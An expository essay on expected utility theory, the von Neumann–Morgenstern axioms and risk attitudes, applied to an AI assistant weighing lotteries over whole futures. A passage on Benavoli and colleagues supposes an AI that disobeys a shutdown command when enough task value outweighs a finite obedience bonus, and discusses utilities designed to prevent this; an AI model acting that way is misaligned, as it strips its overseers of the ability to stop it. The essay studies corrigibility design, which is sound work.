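# Risk attitudes and cardinal utility over lotteries of whole futures

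## Why a ranking of futures does not settle what to do under uncertainty

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A person who follows it assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome. For each action, they multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the products, then pick the action with the highest total. Economists rely on this rule, and so do many researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as the people they serve would want. The rule has long had critics, who usually use gambles for money as examples, but an AI assistant acting on someone's behalf might have to weigh entire futures.

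In *If We Succeed* (2022), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that machines should pursue human objectives, which he describes as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". Each part of that phrase has a technical meaning.

The word *preferences* covers anything a person wants more than something else, whether or not morality is involved. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels quotes a passage from Russell's 2019 book in which Russell explains that he avoids the word "values" because people associate it with ethics, and he wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer.

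A *complete future*, or whole future, is a full course of the world from now on, including everything the person cares about. A new job is not a complete future, since how good it is depends on what comes after it. A forum summary of Russell's book, *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, compares the choice between futures to a choice between films of one's life from start to finish, and objects that nobody could take in all the possible films. That is surely right, and any assistant people build will have to work with rough summaries of futures. But the definition only says what the preferences are about, and people do care how the whole future turns out.

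A *lottery* is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. People choose futures only indirectly, through actions, and an action might lead to one future with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. So when Russell writes of preferences *among lotteries*, he means that a person's objectives include which of these uncertain prospects they would rather face, as well as which future they would like best.

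### The assistance game

Russell and his colleagues formalised this picture in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which introduced what researchers now call the assistance game. Its two players, a human and a robot, share a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation together with what the players do in it. Only the human knows this function. The robot therefore starts with a range of guesses about what the human wants, revises them as it watches the human behave, and acts for the human in the meantime. Almost any behaviour can serve as evidence, and Russell's examples include choices, inaction, commands, requests and permissions. The human also has a reason to teach the robot what they want.

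In one example from the 2016 paper, a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot has learned only that the human prefers paperclips to staples, so θ is above 0.5. That is not enough to decide what to make. If θ is 0.6, the 90 paperclips are worth 54 and the mixed batch is worth 50, so the robot should make paperclips. If θ is 0.52, the paperclips are worth only 46.8 and the mixed batch is still worth 50, so it should make the mixed batch. The right choice depends on how much more the human likes paperclips, even though each option has a certain outcome. A robot that is still unsure about θ when it has to act goes by the average of its guesses.

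The model has used numbers like these ever since. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the value of a plan as the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Ten years later, in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the human and the robot jointly maximise an expected return of the same form. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) scores each round of play with a reward between 0 and 1. These researchers study how the two players can coordinate and how quickly they can learn to do so, but not where the numbers come from.

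Russell's phrase, however, mentions only preferences among lotteries. Writing those preferences as a reward function also assumes that averages of numbers can reproduce them. Researchers on assistance games do sometimes question this assumption. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) starts closer to Russell's phrase, with a human who has preferences between acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. The machine has to learn a utility from those preferences. The paper also drops two of the usual assumptions, that a person can compare any two options and that no outcome matters infinitely more than another.

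### Three futures

Three whole futures are enough to show what a ranking leaves out. In F, humanity flourishes. In M, humanity is safe, and people live decently for a very long time but never do anything very grand. In X, humanity goes extinct soon. Suppose Ada and Ben both rank F over M and M over X.

Now an assistant has to choose between two plans. The cautious plan leads to M for certain. The bold plan has a 70% chance of F and a 30% chance of X. (The probabilities are invented, and no real plan comes with such tidy ones.)

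Ada wants the cautious plan. She thinks M is a fine outcome, nearly as good as F, and would choose the bold plan only if the chance of F were above 90%. Ben wants the bold plan. He thinks M is better than extinction but a sad waste of what humanity could have been, and he would accept any chance of F above 40%. Both understand the plans, and they rank the futures in the same order. An assistant that knows only this shared ranking has no basis for treating them differently, so whichever plan it picks will go against what one of them wants.

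The ranking does settle some choices. If a third plan offered an 80% chance of F and a 20% chance of X, both Ada and Ben would prefer it to the bold plan, because it moves probability from a worse future to a better one. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance. But the ranking alone doesn't settle the choice when one plan has a better best case and the other a better worst case, as is usual when anything important is at stake.

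Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help either. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved a version of this for the way companies train chatbots. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developer trains a model on many such marks. In the paper's example, Model A corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while Model B makes improvements worth 0.2 on each of two other prompts. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although Model A is far better. The theorem is that no training method that uses only these marks, however many, can always find the model the developer would most prefer. A developer doesn't know which prompt the next user will type, so choosing a model is in effect choosing a lottery, and the developer, like the assistant with Ada and Ben, doesn't know how much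 better one outcome is than another.

Engineers commonly fill the gap by assuming that the more often people pick one answer over another, the bigger the improvement. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone will pick a text without an obvious spelling error over the same text with one. Nearly everyone will also pick accurate health information over dangerous advice. The frequencies are about the same, but the second improvement is far more important.

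### Ordinal and cardinal numbers

A ranking can be written as numbers, such as 3 for F, 2 for M and 1 for X, with higher numbers for better futures. Numbers that convey only this order are *ordinal*, and any others in the same order would do equally well. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 describe that person's preferences correctly, and so do 100, 0 and −8. In the early twentieth century, a group of economists including Vilfredo Pareto held that utilities could only be ordinal, because all anyone can observe is which thing a person chooses.

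Averages of ordinal numbers are meaningless because the numbers only show the order of the outcomes. With 3, 2 and 1, the bold plan averages 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4, which is higher than the 2 for M. Changing the 2 to 2.9 keeps the same order but puts M ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with four outcomes, in which an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 also keeps the same order, but it raises the second lottery's average to 5, above the first's.

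*Cardinal* utilities represent the relative sizes of the gaps between futures as well as their order, and only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Temperature is the standard comparison. Ten, twenty and thirty degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit, and the two steps are equal on both scales. Ratios are not preserved, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50. The gaps are enough for choosing between lotteries, because a new zero or unit shifts or stretches every average in the same way and so leaves the best option unchanged.

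With cardinal utilities in hand, the *expected utility* of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first outcome, u₁ is its utility, and so on. We can set the utility of X to 0 and the utility of F to 1 for both Ada and Ben. The bold plan then has expected utility 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 for each of them, and they disagree only because they assign different utilities to M.

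| | F | M | X | Bold plan | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | cautious |
| Ben | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 | bold |

A person can choose between lotteries without cardinal utilities. *Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice* (2025) describes people who judge a lottery by the outcome at a fixed point when its outcomes are ordered from worst to best. Someone who looks at the midpoint of the bold plan sees F and accepts the plan, while someone who looks a tenth of the way up from the bottom sees X and refuses it. The rule compares futures only by their ranking, but an assistant would still have to find out which point the person looks at. That depends on the person's attitude to risk, which the ranking doesn't include.

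### Attitudes to risk

The everyday words for such attitudes come from gambles for money. Suppose someone can choose between $50 for sure and a fair coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. Both are worth $50 on average. A *risk-averse* person takes the sure $50, a *risk-seeking* person takes the toss, and a *risk-neutral* person doesn't mind which.

Expected utility theory allows all three. Suppose that for one person $0 has utility 0, $50 has utility 0.7 and $100 has utility 1, so the first fifty dollars matter more than the second fifty. The toss then has an expected utility of 0.5, so the sure $50, at 0.7, is better. As Russell recounts it, Antoine Arnauld proposed in the seventeenth century that people should maximise the average value of the outcome, and in the eighteenth Daniel Bernoulli measured that value by an inner quantity, utility, instead of by money.

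Expected utility theory does not allow risk aversion about utility itself. A person who follows it must be indifferent between a sure outcome with utility 0.7 and a gamble with an expected utility of 0.7, however bad the gamble's worst outcome is.

That makes Ada harder to describe, because futures don't come in dollars and so there is no average amount to compare with M. She may prefer the cautious plan because she thinks M is nine tenths of the way from extinction to flourishing. Or she may put M about halfway up but be unwilling to run a 30% risk of extinction to get something better. Her choices between these plans could be the same in both cases, and an economist working backwards from them would assign M a value of 0.9 either way. People disagree about whether that figure measures only how good she thinks M is or also reflects her dislike of risk.

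### Two questions

An assistant needs more than the ranking to get numbers it can soundly average. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay for an improvement, which gauges strength of preference without gambles, though it is hard to imagine what Ada would pay to move humanity from M to F. The classic method uses gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if a person's preferences among lotteries meet a few conditions, there are cardinal utilities whose averages reproduce those preferences.

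The other question is whether a rational person must choose between gambles by their average utility. The answer depends largely on one of those conditions, independence, which requires roughly that whatever two lotteries have in common make no difference to the choice between them. Many people violate it in a famous pair of choices, the Allais pattern, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they do so without seeming irrational. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, count expected utility among the standing assumptions of alignment research and argue that rational agents need not comply with it. Although Whitfill and Slocum pay attention to what rankings leave out, they make independence part of their definition of a preference.

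An assistant could not stay neutral on this second question. Russell warns that a machine that assumed people were perfectly rational would conclude that someone who lost at chess had wanted to lose, so a machine has to allow for mistakes. Suppose no set of utilities fits Ada's choices among gambles. If she is making a mistake, like the chess player, the assistant should look past those choices to what she really wants. If she isn't, an assistant that replaces her preferences with the nearest set of utilities will sometimes take risks with the future that she has thought about and turned down.

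## The theorem that turns choices between lotteries into utilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the exact conditions under which some set of utilities fits a person's choices between lotteries, such as Ada's. When those conditions hold, the person is, in effect, maximising average utility.

### The four conditions

Write pA + (1 − p)B for the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. A and B can be futures, or they can be lotteries themselves. In modern form the conditions, or axioms, are these:

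- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the person finds at least one of them at least as good as the other.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Continuity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then for some probability p the person finds pA + (1 − p)C exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: A is at least as good as B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p above zero.

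The theorem covers all lotteries over a finite set of futures. A person's preferences among these lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each future, such that the person finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so any other function that works has the form au + b, where a is positive.

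The theorem also assumes that people care only about the final chance of each outcome, so they treat a half chance of winning a half chance of F as a quarter chance of F. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this background assumption as a fifth axiom, called Reduction.

It is easy to show that anyone who ranks lotteries by their average utility satisfies the axioms. Averages are ordinary numbers, so the ranking is complete and transitive. Continuity holds because, as p rises from 0 to 1, the average utility of pA + (1 − p)C moves smoothly from C's utility to A's and must equal B's at some point between. Independence holds because mixing in C adds the same amount to both sides, and that amount cancels. The converse is more surprising: anyone who satisfies the axioms ranks lotteries by the average of some utility function.

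Completeness is a demanding axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether everyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, and whole futures differ in far more ways than that. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends the axiom in *On expected utility* (2022) with a story in which God lets someone inspect possible worlds for as long as they like before choosing between lotteries over them. If the person can't compare two lotteries, God lets a dog pick, and Carlsmith sees no reason to leave the choice to the dog. Incomparable options pose a more practical problem for an assistant. Benavoli and colleagues show that when people must choose between options they can't compare, their answers may change from one occasion to the next, and a machine will wrongly classify a reasonable person as erratic.

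### Building the numbers

The construction uses a question now known as the standard gamble, an idea that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926. The worst future, X, has utility u(X) = 0, and the best, F, has u(F) = 1. The person compares M for certain with a gamble that yields F with probability p and X otherwise. The value of p at which they find the two equally good is u(M).

Ada's turning point was 90% and Ben's was 40%, which is where the utilities of 0.9 and 0.4 came from. So far, each number is based on only one answer. Proving that these utilities also predict every other choice requires the axioms, and the proof runs roughly as follows.

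We start with gambles between F and X only, where Independence guarantees that a higher chance of F is always better. To compare a 90% chance of F with a 50% chance, we can line up the two gambles so that both yield F in the same 50% of cases and X in the same 10%. In the remaining 40%, the first yields F and the second yields X. Since F is better than X, and the shared parts make no difference, the 90% gamble is better.

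The next step is to match each future with an equally good gamble. M lies between F and X, so by continuity some p makes the gamble exactly as good as M. Only one p can do this, because a higher p makes the gamble better.

The third step replaces each future in a lottery with its matching gamble. Suppose there is a fourth future, R, in which civilisation collapses and only slowly recovers, and Ada finds R exactly as good as an even chance of F or X, so u(R) = 0.5. A plan offers her a 60% chance of M and a 40% chance of R. Independence lets us replace M with a 90% chance of F and otherwise X, and R with a 50% chance of F and otherwise X, without making the plan any better or worse to her.

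Now the plan is a lottery whose prizes are lotteries. By Reduction, it is equivalent to a single lottery that gives F with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 and X otherwise. That sum is also the plan's expected utility. The same steps turn any lottery into a gamble between F and X in which the chance of F equals the lottery's expected utility, and a higher chance of F is always better. We can therefore infer, without asking Ada, that she prefers this plan, at 0.74, to the bold plan, at 0.7.

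Only the zero and the unit of the scale can still be chosen freely. If an economist sets X at 1 and F at 5, Ada's utility for M has to be 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6.

### The theorem starts from lotteries

The theorem can't derive utilities from a ranking of futures alone. Ada's and Ben's utilities differ only because they answered the question about gambles differently. According to HET Website's *The Early Debates*, several economists, including Paul Samuelson and William Baumol, at first condemned the theorem for bringing back the cardinal utilities that Pareto's followers had rejected. They had missed that the theory starts with preferences over lotteries and derives the utilities of outcomes from them.

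If someone has ranked ten futures from best to worst, the theorem implies that eight standard gambles fix all the utilities, and those settle every choice among the infinitely many lotteries over the ten. This would be very useful to an assistant, which can't ask about every plan in advance. But it depends on the person's preferences satisfying the axioms. If Ada violates independence, her eight answers may not predict her other choices, and an assistant that asked her about different gambles might arrive at different utilities. The theorem also leaves open what the utilities measure beyond her choices.

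### A risk that no gain could justify

A third person, Cleo, ranks F, M and X as Ada and Ben do but won't accept any chance of extinction, however small, for any gain. She prefers M to a gamble that gives F with probability 0.999999 and X otherwise, and she still prefers M however close to 1 the probability gets. At exactly 1, she prefers F. No probability makes the gamble and M equally good to her, so she violates continuity and the standard gamble gives no number for M. If u(M) were 1, M would be as good as F, but she prefers F. If u(M) were less than 1, some gamble with a chance of extinction would have to be better than M, and to her none is.

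The usual answer is that hardly anyone acts as if no chance of death, however small, were worth taking for $10, though many people say this. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, despite a tiny chance of being killed by a car. Carlsmith adds that the chance of death can be so small that walking a few blocks to a better restaurant is vastly more dangerous.

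Cleo could fairly distinguish her own death from humanity's extinction and say that she accepts only the first risk. But no real plan guarantees M, because every plan carries some chance of extinction, if only from an asteroid. She therefore can't avoid the risk of extinction altogether and can only choose the smallest one. If she keeps the other axioms, she has to prefer whatever plan makes extinction least likely, even when the alternative raises the chance of extinction by only a trillionth and would otherwise lead to F instead of M.

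Carlsmith makes a similar point about torture. Someone who would rather eat at McDonald's than take any gamble between a gourmet meal and torture should also pay real money to make the gourmet meal certain, however close to certain it already was. He admits that this argument is weaker than those for the other axioms, since the person can answer that they really do hate torture, but he says they should then be organising their whole life around avoiding it. Anyone who thinks that F is infinitely good has the same problem in the other direction, because they would give up M for any chance of F.

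The other answer is to let Cleo violate continuity and give her a different kind of utility. Each outcome gets a list of numbers, in order of priority, instead of a single number. We compare two outcomes by the first number on each list, and go on to the second only if the first numbers are equal. Mathematicians call such utilities *non-Archimedean*, because no amount of a lower-priority good adds up to even the smallest difference in a higher-priority one.

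Benavoli and colleagues want to use utilities like these to design a useful AI system that shuts down when its user tells it to and neither prevents nor causes the command. Suppose the designers give the machine a bonus of 100 for obeying. If each task it could finish by disobeying is worth 10, eleven tasks outweigh the bonus, and more tasks would outweigh any larger finite bonus. An infinite bonus also fails, because all obedient actions would then be infinitely good and their utilities wouldn't distinguish useful actions from useless ones. With two priority levels, obedience first and the tasks second, the machine obeys however many tasks are at stake and picks the most useful obedient action.

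The paper acknowledges that this approach has limits. Ideally it would also put "do not kill" at the top of the list, but driving a car always carries some chance of killing someone, so a machine that took the rule literally might refuse to drive out for coffee. It considers shutdown easier because the command is clear and designers can plan for what happens afterwards, as airlines do by keeping a pilot next to the autopilot. Extinction is much more like the driving case, because almost anything an assistant does on a large scale changes the chance of extinction a little. A top priority on avoiding it would therefore decide nearly every choice before the lower levels were considered. These preferences are coherent, but few people who say that no risk of extinction is acceptable would want an assistant to act on them.

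### Does the shared branch matter?

The proof relies more on independence than on continuity, and people dispute independence more. Suppose a plan moves one percentage point of probability from M to X. That lowers Ada's expected utility by 0.9 of a point, and each point moved from M to F raises it by 0.1. So she wants nine extra points of F for each extra point of extinction, while Ben wants only two thirds of a point. Independence requires this rate of exchange to stay constant, so Ada must want the same nine points whether the risk of extinction rises from 0% to 1% or from 50% to 51%. The economist Jacob Marschak drew this as a triangle of lotteries, in which the lines joining equally good lotteries are straight and parallel.

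Why should the rate be constant? Suppose there is a 50% chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity whatever the assistant does. If it hits, both plans end in X, so Ada has no reason to prefer either. If it misses, the assistant's plan takes effect, and the choice is the same as when there is no asteroid, where Ada prefers the cautious plan to the bold one. Only one of these branches will happen, and what would have happened in the other can't make it better or worse. So it seems Ada should still prefer the cautious plan.

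This argument is nearly as old as the theorem, although von Neumann and Morgenstern's book doesn't state the axiom. According to Fishburn and Wakker's *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, the two men assumed it without stating it. They applied probabilities to whole classes of equally good lotteries instead of to single lotteries, which makes sense only if swapping one lottery for an equally good one never changes the value of a mixture. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared this with mass, where swapping an object for another of the same mass never changes the total. Experiments established this for mass, but Fishburn and Wakker note that experiments on risk have contradicted the corresponding assumption about lotteries. Marschak and John Nash published the axiom in 1950. Samuelson accepted it the same year after, he wrote, "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'".

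Those words fully answer the objection, made by some economists, that independence rules out goods mattering together, as a left shoe does with a right one. HET Website explains why with an example of two travel agencies. One gives away a ticket to Paris and the other a ticket to London, and you prefer Paris. Now each agency replaces its ticket with London theatre vouchers 20% of the time. The vouchers go well with a trip to London, but nobody gets both, so they give you no reason to switch agencies.

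The case is different if a film set in Paris replaces the vouchers. If you had hoped for the Paris ticket and got the film, you might spend it cursing your luck, whereas someone who had hoped for London might enjoy it. So you might now choose the London agency. Nobody gets both the film and the ticket here either, but the thought of the ticket you didn't get can spoil the film.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a case from the economist Mark Machina that doesn't depend on disappointment. A mother has one treat. She would slightly rather give it to her son than to her daughter, but she would most like to toss a coin for it. Independence rules this out. Tossing the coin has the same result as choosing the son if he wins, and a result she likes slightly less if he loses, so she should prefer to give him the treat outright. She prefers the coin because it is fair, and its fairness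 depends on both possible outcomes together.

Defenders of independence reply that these examples describe the outcomes incompletely. A film watched in disappointment isn't the same outcome as a film watched happily, and a treat won in a fair toss isn't the same as one handed over by a parent with a favourite. This may well be right, but it shows that the argument for independence needs more than the fact that only one branch will happen, which is true of every lottery and which the mother already knows. The argument also needs the premise that everything a person may reasonably care about belongs inside a single branch. Ada might reject that premise, because the cautious plan guaranteed humanity's survival when there was no asteroid, and she may have wanted the guarantee itself. No plan can offer that guarantee once the asteroid is added, so she may decide that she might as well try for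 F. The Allais pattern is a similar change of mind about money.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

A lottery has known probabilities, but nobody can tell an assistant the exact chance that a plan will end in extinction. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage addressed this problem by deriving probabilities from preferences. For example, someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails presumably thinks heads is more likely. In Savage's theory, a person chooses between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. If the person's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, they determine a single set of probabilities, which represents the person's beliefs, and a set of utilities that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

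Savage's counterpart to independence is the *sure-thing principle*. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, the choice between them shouldn't depend on what that shared outcome is. In Fishburn and Wakker's example, two bets on a three-horse race both pay $3 if the first horse wins and differ if it loses. Whichever bet you prefer, you should still prefer it if both paid $4 instead of $3. The principle is equivalent to independence when the probabilities are known and only the probability of each outcome matters, but in general it is weaker. Together with the usual ordering and continuity conditions, it implies only that a person adds up a separate score for each state. The same future could score well in one state and badly in another for reasons unrelated to probability. To get expected utility, Savage also had to assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state.

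Whole futures fit this framework badly. Savage's theorem requires preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states, including acts that lead to the same outcome in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is an act that results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. That act is odd, but the same kind of act with whole futures as outcomes is contradictory, because a future in which the asteroid misses can't happen in a state where it hits. To apply the theorem, Ada would need preferences about these contradictory acts.

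Benavoli and colleagues work in Savage's framework but avoid his assumption that an outcome's worth doesn't depend on the state. Their robot learns a utility for each act directly from the human's choices, without first splitting it into a probability and a utility of outcomes. This requires less of the human, but the robot learns less from her choices. If Ada turns down the bold plan, the robot may not know whether she thinks extinction is likely or just thinks M is nearly as good as F. An assistant that knows more than Ada about the risks would need to know which, because it could correct her estimate of the risk but would have to respect her preference.

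## What the utility numbers measure

Ada's answer to the standard gamble gave M a utility of 0.9. People use the word "utility" for at least three different things, so this number doesn't imply that she thinks M is nine tenths of the way from extinction to flourishing.

"Utility" can mean the number the theorem gives, which for M is the chance of F at which Ada is indifferent between the gamble and M. It can also mean her *strength of preference*, which is how much more she wants M than X, compared with how much more she wants F than M. She could judge that without considering any gambles. People also use "utility" for how good a future is, which can differ from how much someone wants it. Ada might badly want her own country to lead humanity to F without thinking this would make F any better. If she always wants better futures more, all three measures put the futures in the same order, but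 they may space them differently.

John Broome's *Lessons from economics* advises moral philosophers to stop using "utility" for a person's good. Economists use the word that way when they judge policies, but they also use it for any numbers that represent a person's preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), some theorists think utilities correspond to something real, such as strength of desire or perceived goodness, while others, including many economists, think they are only a convenient way to represent preferences. From here on, "utility" means only the number derived from a person's preferences between gambles.

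### Why the theorem leaves goodness open

Ada's utilities for X, M and F are 0, 0.9 and 1. Their squares, 0, 0.81 and 1, rank the futures in the same order. Suppose the squares measure how good she thinks the futures are. Then her utility is the square root of goodness, and we can describe her as maximising the average square root of goodness. She makes the same choices under this description.

In general, if g measures goodness, her utility can be

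u = f(g)

where f is any increasing function. The theorem fixes u, apart from its zero and unit, but it doesn't fix f, because the axioms mention only preferences between lotteries. If f is a straight line, gaps in utility match gaps in goodness. If f is concave, meaning that it gets flatter as it rises, equal steps in goodness add less and less utility. Ada will then turn down some gambles that have a higher average goodness than the safe option.

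Broome credits the economist Kenneth Arrow with seeing this in 1951. Arrow also saw that a government that used these numbers to decide how to share out income would be letting the shares depend on "the tastes of individuals for gambling". Von Neumann and Morgenstern had been less clear. They wrote about comparing differences in utility, but Wakker (1994), in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, points to a footnote where they say that such comparisons are not part of their formal system.

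### Bernoulli's hypothesis

Broome calls the claim that f is a straight line, so that expected utility is average goodness, *Bernoulli's hypothesis*. Daniel Bernoulli called what he averaged *emolumentum*, a Latin word Broome would translate as "good" or "benefit". Bernoulli showed that a person can reasonably be averse to risks to money. He could have said the same about risks to benefit but didn't, and according to Broome nobody else seems to have for two centuries.

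The hypothesis has odd consequences. Suppose that how good a day is for someone depends only on how many hours she spends thinking about philosophy, and that each hour adds the same amount. The hypothesis then implies that one hour for certain is exactly as good for her as an even chance of two hours or none. Broome thinks the certain hour may well be better. Applied to whole futures, the hypothesis implies that a future halfway between extinction and flourishing is no better than an even chance of either.

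Broome suspects that economists accepted the hypothesis because the word "utility" misled them. In von Neumann–Morgenstern theory, "utility function" is a technical term defined by its role in choices under risk. But the economist John Harsanyi appealed to the name in 1975 when he argued that the numbers mainly show how important various goals are to a person.

A better defence starts with what it means for one improvement to be bigger than another. Suppose Ada prefers M to an even chance of F or X, where F is better than M and X is worse. Then the possible loss from M to X counts for more with her than the equally likely gain from M to F. Perhaps that is all we mean when we call the step between M and X bigger than the step between M and F.

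Broome thinks this argument is weak on its own, since Ada might refuse the gamble only because risk is bad. He thinks it becomes much stronger if the same numbers also determine how to weigh one person's interests against another's, as Harsanyi proved they do under some further assumptions.

### Is there a separate scale of well-being?

Harsanyi believed his proof supported utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi had added up utilities from gambles without showing that they measure well-being. John Weymark later formalized the objection. Any increasing transformation of a utility function ranks outcomes in the same order, so he and Sen saw no reason to treat the untransformed version as the measure of well-being.

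Harsanyi replied that if a policymaker is going to add up these numbers anyway, refusing to call them welfare is a "camouflage operation". Sen wrote an imaginary conversation in which one character asks what welfare numbers could stand for, if not utilities from gambles. The other answers that they reflect his own views about how well off people are and how large the gaps are.

Most of the literature has sided with Sen, though Fleurbaey and Mongin say in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (2016) that economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to endorse his critique without examining it further. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark conceded that Broome and Mathias Risse had found a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he didn't think it saved Harsanyi's argument.

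Hilary Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that "well-being" never had a precise scale for Sen to appeal to. Suppose someone asks whether a cubic package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. "Twice as big" could mean twice the side length, twice the area of a face or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Everyone agrees that $100 does more for a person who is struggling to eat than for the same person when comfortable, but such remarks may also be too loose to decide between Ada's utilities and their squares. If so, the dispute is "a semantic storm in a teacup", because Harsanyi was making a vague word precise.

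Greaves looks for other ways to set the scale. If happiness is all that matters, we could count the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, or measure whatever in the brain happiness turns out to depend on. But the number of levels between two states may not match how much the difference between them matters. We could also divide a life into parts, such as health, education and housing, whose contributions add up, but she doubts that those particular contributions are independent enough for this to work.

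Her argument makes it hard to claim that Ada is averse to risk about value, because the claim requires a scale of value that doesn't come from gambles. "Sixty per cent of the way from extinction to flourishing" may be no more precise than "twice as big". Still, a rough scale is enough for some purposes. If Ada is sure that the step from X to M is about as big as the step from M to F, yet demands a 90% chance of F before she will give up M, it is natural to call her cautious. We could deny this only by telling her she is wrong about which gaps she finds equal.

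### Comparing gambles with strength of preference

In "Classic and Current Notions of 'Measurable Utility'" (1954), Daniel Ellsberg warned that the older idea of how intensely people want things differed from the new numbers derived from gambles. In *Relative Risk Aversion* (1982), the decision analysts Dyer and Sarin turned this difference into a measure of a person's attitude to risk.

In Dyer and Sarin's example, someone finds three oranges exactly as good as an even chance of eight oranges or none. The gamble averages four oranges, so by the usual definition this person is risk-averse. But suppose they prefer three oranges to none just as strongly as they prefer eight to three. Then three oranges is halfway between none and eight on their own scale, and a coin toss between none and eight ought to be worth about three oranges to them. They like additional oranges less and less, and the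 risk itself doesn't bother them. Dyer and Sarin call such a person *relatively risk neutral*. Someone with the same strengths of preference who found the toss only as good as two oranges would be *relatively risk averse*.

For goods that come in amounts, the definition compares two curves. Write u for utility and v for strength of preference. Economists measure how sharply each curve bends by

r = −u″/u′ and m = −v″/v′

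where one prime means the slope and two primes mean the rate at which the slope changes. A person is relatively risk averse wherever r is greater than m. The results can be surprising. A person who is neutral about gambles for money but gets less and less out of each further dollar counts as risk-seeking, because only a taste for risk could make up for the declining value of the money.

Whole futures don't come in amounts, so these formulas don't apply to them directly, but the test with the oranges does. An assistant could look for a future that Ada places halfway between X and F, and ask whether she prefers it to a coin toss between X and F.

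Finding that halfway future is the hard part. Dyer and Sarin consider three ways to measure strength of preference. Using lotteries assumes that strength of preference matches utility, which is the question at issue. Asking how much someone would pay for an improvement works only if the value of the money doesn't depend on which improvement they get. That's a bad assumption for whole futures, because they already include what Ada has left to spend, and money is worth nothing to her in X. That leaves introspection, which an observer can't check against her choices.

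Wakker gives this as the most fundamental reason the approach fell out of favour, and he mentions two others. Later experiments suggested that measurement errors and people distorting probabilities could explain the apparent differences between the curves. The approach also stays within expected utility theory, so it can't account for people who violate independence. Wakker prefers to keep one scale of value for all purposes and to represent any additional caution as a way of weighting probabilities.

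### One refusal, two reasons

Suppose Dora, Emil and Grace have the same strength of preference, with F at 100, M at 60 and X at 0. Each has to choose between M for certain and the bold plan, which has a 70% chance of F and a 30% chance of X.

Dora averages these values, and Emil averages their square roots. Grace leaves the values unchanged but treats a 70% chance of F as a 49% chance (0.7² = 0.49). Her rule is an instance of risk-weighted expected utility, philosopher Lara Buchak's theory that lets people give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would.

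| | Bold plan | M for certain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | 60 | bold |
| Emil | 0.7 × √100 = 7 | √60 ≈ 7.75 | cautious |
| Grace | 0.7² × 100 = 49 | 60 | cautious |

Even Dora is cautious in one sense. Suppose humanity has a thousand times as many resources in F as in M. Someone who thought every unit of resources equally valuable would give up M for any chance of F above 0.1%. Dora wants a chance above 60%, because she thinks M already contains most of what matters. This is *diminishing marginal utility* of resources, not a dislike of risk. The textbook chapter *Risk* points out that money could have diminishing marginal utility even for someone who loves the thrill of a gamble.

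Emil has the same view of resources, but he is also averse to risk about value. He refuses the bold plan although it has a higher average value than M. He still satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and his utilities are the square roots of his values.

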